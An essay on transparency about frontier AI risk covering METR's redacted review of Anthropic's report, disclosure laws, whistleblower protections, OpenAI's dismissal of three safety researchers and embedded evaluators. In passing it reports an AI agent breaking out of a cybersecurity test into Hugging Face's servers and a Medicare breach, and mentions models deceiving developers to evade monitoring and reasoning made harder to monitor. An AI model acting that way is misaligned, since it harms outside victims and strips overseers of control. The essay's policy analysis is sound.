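Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December Pip White, who runs the company's UK and Ireland business, refused. White (2026) called METR's findings serious and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, acknowledging the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but arguing that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

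Byrne has the better argument. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so giving it the report would not directly speed up a competitor. The report could still leak, and a leak becomes more likely as more people see it. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting only a few members read the report in a secure room.

Under the American right-to-know law, a plant can keep a chemical's exact name as a trade secret, but it must give a general description and justify the secrecy to the EPA. Anyone can ask the EPA to review the claim, and a doctor who needs the name to treat a patient can get it. With METR's report, Anthropic decided what to redact. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it described the important ones as well as it could. No public official checked whether each redaction was necessary.

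The redactions matter because a company's public summary can leave out important information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

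In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and readers of the public version of the report would have had little reason to suspect this.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She gives three reasons. AI companies could learn safety methods from each other, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from faster AI development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators themselves did good work. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete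 openness impossible.

Her last reason applies to METR's report, since readers can't judge an investigation when most of its best evidence is missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if there could be no report without them. Anthropic could insist on redactions because it gave METR access voluntarily. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena the company, which would not require its consent.

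The AI Futures Project would go much further. Its plan for an agreement between the United States and China includes near-total openness about AI research, so that roughly anything one AI researcher can see, everyone can see (Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). This would remove the commercial objection, because no company would have secrets for the others to copy. It would also give everyone the methods for building dangerous models, so it makes sense only alongside the plan's other part, in which the two governments jointly control who can build them.

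### Needless alarm

Companies and officials sometimes keep quiet because they fear people will overreact. The encryption findings did cause alarm. On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief.

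Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week. Anthropic and OpenAI then published their statement, partly to calm things down. Bitcoin rose by about 3% but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

Both notices might be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. The agencies could have avoided some of the confusion by explaining this once, in one place. More secrecy might have delayed the alarm, but rumours about encryption were already circulating in November, before any official had spoken.

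There is also little sign that ordinary warnings about AI cause panic. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about extinction raised people's concern only slightly. But people who have reacted to several false alarms may ignore the next warning, which is a reason to say how likely and how urgent a danger is. The joint statement did this only briefly.

### Disclosure that informs nobody

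A company can publish a lot without telling people anything useful. California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses can be sued for leaving out a warning but rarely for adding an unnecessary one, so Californians see warnings in car parks, hotels and coffee shops. Most of these warnings don't explain how large the risk is.

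Readers often can't check AI risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. The report also depended heavily on evidence that readers could not see, including internal tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

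Still, METR could criticise the report only because Anthropic had published it, and readers who would never have spotted the problems themselves could read about them in METR's review. An outside expert with access to the full evidence can make a public document much more useful. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted version of another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed both its argument and the redactions in the public version.

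The pollution inventory measured releases from every plant in pounds, so a journalist could rank all the plants in a state. Cotra thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for anything similar, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. If so, a law that only required longer reports would achieve little. It would be better to require every company to report the same few facts, such as how many times its agents broke into other people's systems and how long the company took to notice.

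### What the law requires

Three laws now set the main disclosure duties for frontier AI companies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Those with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California | Those that sell or offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ operations |
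| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment | A safety framework and similar reports | A summary of the training data |
| What they must report to officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and regular summaries of the risks from models used internally | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay, and technical documents on request |
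| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

EU rules give officials more information about AI risks than they give the public. Most of the leading companies have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to deal with the largest risks. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

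SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. METR did something similar voluntarily in its November report. The law also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report dangers.

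Much remains secret even when companies obey all three laws, and the voluntary White House Accord did not change this. Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, so residents will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The public also has no right to see the evidence behind a risk assessment, the training methods, or test results for models that a company uses only internally.

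The definitions of an incident leave a larger gap. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53. Had it been required to report, the 15-day deadline would have passed on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. The report would have gone to California officials, not to the Australian government.

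New York's definition closely follows California's, so its shorter deadline would not have helped either. The EU's rules cover serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but they mainly concern models on the European market. It is unclear how far they apply to a model that a company has never released.

Other governments are still deciding what to require. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the Medicare breach gave ministers another argument for it. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister in September what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether they were adequate. In her letter, published by the House of Commons (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A law written for cases like Australia's would have to require the company to tell the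 victim directly, wherever the victim is, even when nobody has been hurt.

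## Can AI company employees speak about risks?

AI company employees can criticise their employers more freely than in early 2024, but they still have little protection if they reveal something an employer wants to keep secret. The federal bill that would help them most hasn't passed.

AI company employees often see problems before anyone else. An engineer may see a model misbehave months before a regulator or customer hears about it. Any right the public has to know about AI risks therefore often depends on employees being able to speak about them.

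Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help AI company employees much, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, such as an accountant who finds fraud. A researcher who thinks a model could escape from a test usually has no illegal act to report, since few laws set security standards for such tests.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign when he resigned that year, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

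The news site Vox published details of the agreements in May. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then told former staff that it would not enforce the promises.

But a threat like this can silence people even if no one carries it out. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing them all by speaking up. The expected loss is $200,000, and most of the benefit of the warning would go to other people. Someone with a family and a mortgage might reasonably keep quiet.

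OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company even if every fact in it is already public. It kept its confidentiality agreements, which most technology companies use and which forbid revealing private company information, even in praise. A former employee can now say that OpenAI is reckless, but may not be free to publish internal test results as evidence.

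### The Right to Warn letter

Two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies knew a lot about the risks of their systems but had only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They added that until governments could oversee the companies properly, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account.

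The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company won't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with someone's vested equity.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff discuss risks with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
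4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The fourth is the most demanding. The signers accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go public. But they didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. A company and an employee whose warning it had ignored would probably disagree about whether its hotline was good enough.

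Eleven of the signers had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but none of them worked for an AI company.

VentureBeat reported at the time that OpenAI had said it would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements, a commitment that met part of the first principle. In July the company told a group of senators that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March, before the letter came out, and that its employee handbook banned retaliation and allowed staff to report to any government agency. Anthropic promised in October 2024 that any non-disparagement clause it used would leave people free to raise safety concerns.

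These policies cover much of the first principle and some of the second. They don't include the fourth, which would allow employees to publish a company's secrets as a last resort. A company would be unlikely to agree to that voluntarily, because it would have to trust each of its thousands of employees to judge when publishing was justified.

Pressure on employees can also be less formal than a contract. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what the company considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

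### William Saunders's testimony

One of the signers, William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified before a US Senate subcommittee that September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

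An outsider could hardly have discovered this by using ChatGPT. It also illustrates the gap in the law, because leaving a model poorly protected from a company's own engineers is dangerous but not obviously a crime. Saunders spoke about it only after he resigned.

He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of careful testing. He said that the team responsible for controlling future, more capable systems no longer existed, and that its leaders and many of its researchers had quit after struggling to get the resources they needed. These are one former employee's judgements, and the company might describe these events differently. The claim about stolen models is more useful to a regulator because it is specific enough to check against security records.

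Saunders told the senators that they should make it safe and easy for insiders to talk to them. He asked for a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees. He also asked for outside testing of models before and after release.

### What whistleblower law covers now

The US has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protections for private employees generally cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of legal violations.

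California's SB 53 added protections for some AI workers in January 2026. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | AI company employees, with contractors added in the 2026 version |
| What they can report | A breach of SB 53, or a danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A legal violation, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
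| Status | In force | Not passed as of late August 2026 |

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out most of a company's staff. The law may not cover a salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing a model, or an engineer who finds a flaw by accident. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

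SB 53's threshold for harm is also a problem. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in June 2026 that a model might break out of its cybersecurity test and reach another company's servers, as one reached Hugging Face's a month later. To be protected under SB 53 for reporting the danger, the employee would have had to argue that dozens of people might be badly hurt or that the damage might exceed $1 billion. The federal bill would require only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues discuss the same incident and conclude that it's unclear whether existing law would have protected such a warning.

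SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have acted anyway for a legitimate reason. Without such a rule, retaliation cases are very hard to win. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

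Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress almost always passes the defence bill. In a discouraging sign, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

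SB 53 and the federal bill are designed for reports to officials or managers, and neither gives employees a general right to hand documents to a newspaper. An employee who wants to warn the public, as the Right to Warn signers did, still has to rely on the company's tolerance or leave.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued a public warning in September 2026, and the speaker of New York's city council then invited him to testify. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he appeared on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies. Resigning gave him a large audience but ended his access to inside information. New models arrive so often that a former employee's knowledge of a company goes out of date within months.

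### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around early October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company replied the next day. The table also includes the researchers' social media posts and what OpenAI told Forlini for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

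| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job | It has not linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident |
| Wang | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission for recruiting, had asked for the access to end, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes | It has given no specific public reason |
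| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |
| All three | They did not leak information to the press, and do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required | An investigation found a pattern of misconduct and violations of clear policies on sensitive information |

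The three deny leaking the information behind a 1 September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. The article described a supposed new design that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to prevent this. In their letter, the three argue that they had no reason to leak the information because the article damaged that work. This is plausible but doesn't prove that they weren't the source. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

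The two accounts overlap more than they appear to in the public argument. Korbak could have shared something with METR that OpenAI's rules did not allow, while sincerely trying to help a safety investigation. OpenAI would call this mishandling information, even if Korbak would consider it part of his job. According to the letter, internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. If so, OpenAI's claim that every relevant policy was clear is harder to believe, but someone could also more easily have broken a rule without meaning to.

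OpenAI says it didn't dismiss three safety researchers for speaking out, but no one can check that without knowing why it did dismiss them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its work requires "a high degree of trust", which could apply to almost any dismissal. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence about former employees.

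In an earlier case, The Decoder reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling very advanced AI, later said that the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. His account resembles Balesni's, but in both cases the public has mostly heard the employee's side.

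Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak and that nobody knows what is allowed. They asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful even if OpenAI is right about all three, since people who don't know the rules will tend to avoid anything that might break them.

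SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, because it protects reports to managers and certain public authorities, and METR is a private nonprofit. An employee might therefore be safer reporting a concern to the state attorney general than discussing it with the expert the company had hired to investigate.

### Signing a petition and revealing a secret

According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which popularized the term "pacing," a term Wang had coined. OpenAI endorsed the statement and fired Wang about two months later.

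Her case doesn't show that OpenAI punished her for her views on pacing, and neither side says so. But it shows that a petition is weak evidence of employees' freedom to speak, because a company can allow one and still fire someone who discloses a particular problem. The signers revealed no test results, named no unsafe model, and took a position that their employer was happy to support.

The public can learn from a petition that hundreds of insiders are worried, but not whether a recent model tried to deceive its testers or whether managers ignored a warning about it. Employees who know such things are usually bound by confidentiality agreements.

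Former OpenAI employees have become freer to criticize the company. In a public letter under their own names in 2026, the three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. Under the company's old exit agreements, they might have had to give up their shares to publish the letter. They were still careful about details, and wrote a good deal about their dismissals but very little about what they knew of OpenAI's models.

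### What embedded evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators may be able to tell the public things that employees can't. After Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's arrangement began first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which publishes the results of its own risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

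OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception.

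| | Employee | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the job requires | Much like an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Who can publish | The company decides | METR | Each assessor |
| What the company can do | Forbid the release of confidential information | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
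| Can they reveal the limits on what they say? | Often not, if the limits are confidential | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The last row matters because readers would mistake an incomplete report for a complete one if a company could remove evidence and also forbid an evaluator to mention the removal. In November, METR used its right to disclose such removals to warn readers about Anthropic's redactions. Employees who leave something out because of a confidentiality agreement may be unable to give a similar warning.

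A right to request a delay is less serious than a veto, but even a short delay can matter. If an assessor found a dangerous flaw a week before a model's release and agreed to wait a month, customers would have the model for about three weeks before they could read about the flaw. But a delay could also give OpenAI time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he is glad the programme exists at all, thinks OpenAI chose good partners, and hopes it will lead to something broader. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

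Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI didn't end its work with METR, which is one of the four assessors. The limited scope is closer to their fear about access, though OpenAI might have planned the same limits anyway.

Evaluators have some advantages over employees. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, so they don't face Kokotajlo's choice. They also have their own employer to defend them, and publishing is part of their job. But both companies give them access voluntarily. Unlike a bank dealing with its supervisors, an AI company could decline to renew an evaluator's agreement because it disliked the findings.

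Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them which results look odd and which records to ask for, because six people can't read everything at a company with thousands of staff. If employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly with METR, the evaluators will learn less, even with a broad right to publish. OpenAI's November protocols include rules on discussions between assessors and employees. Rules that staff can understand and trust would provide part of what the three researchers asked for.
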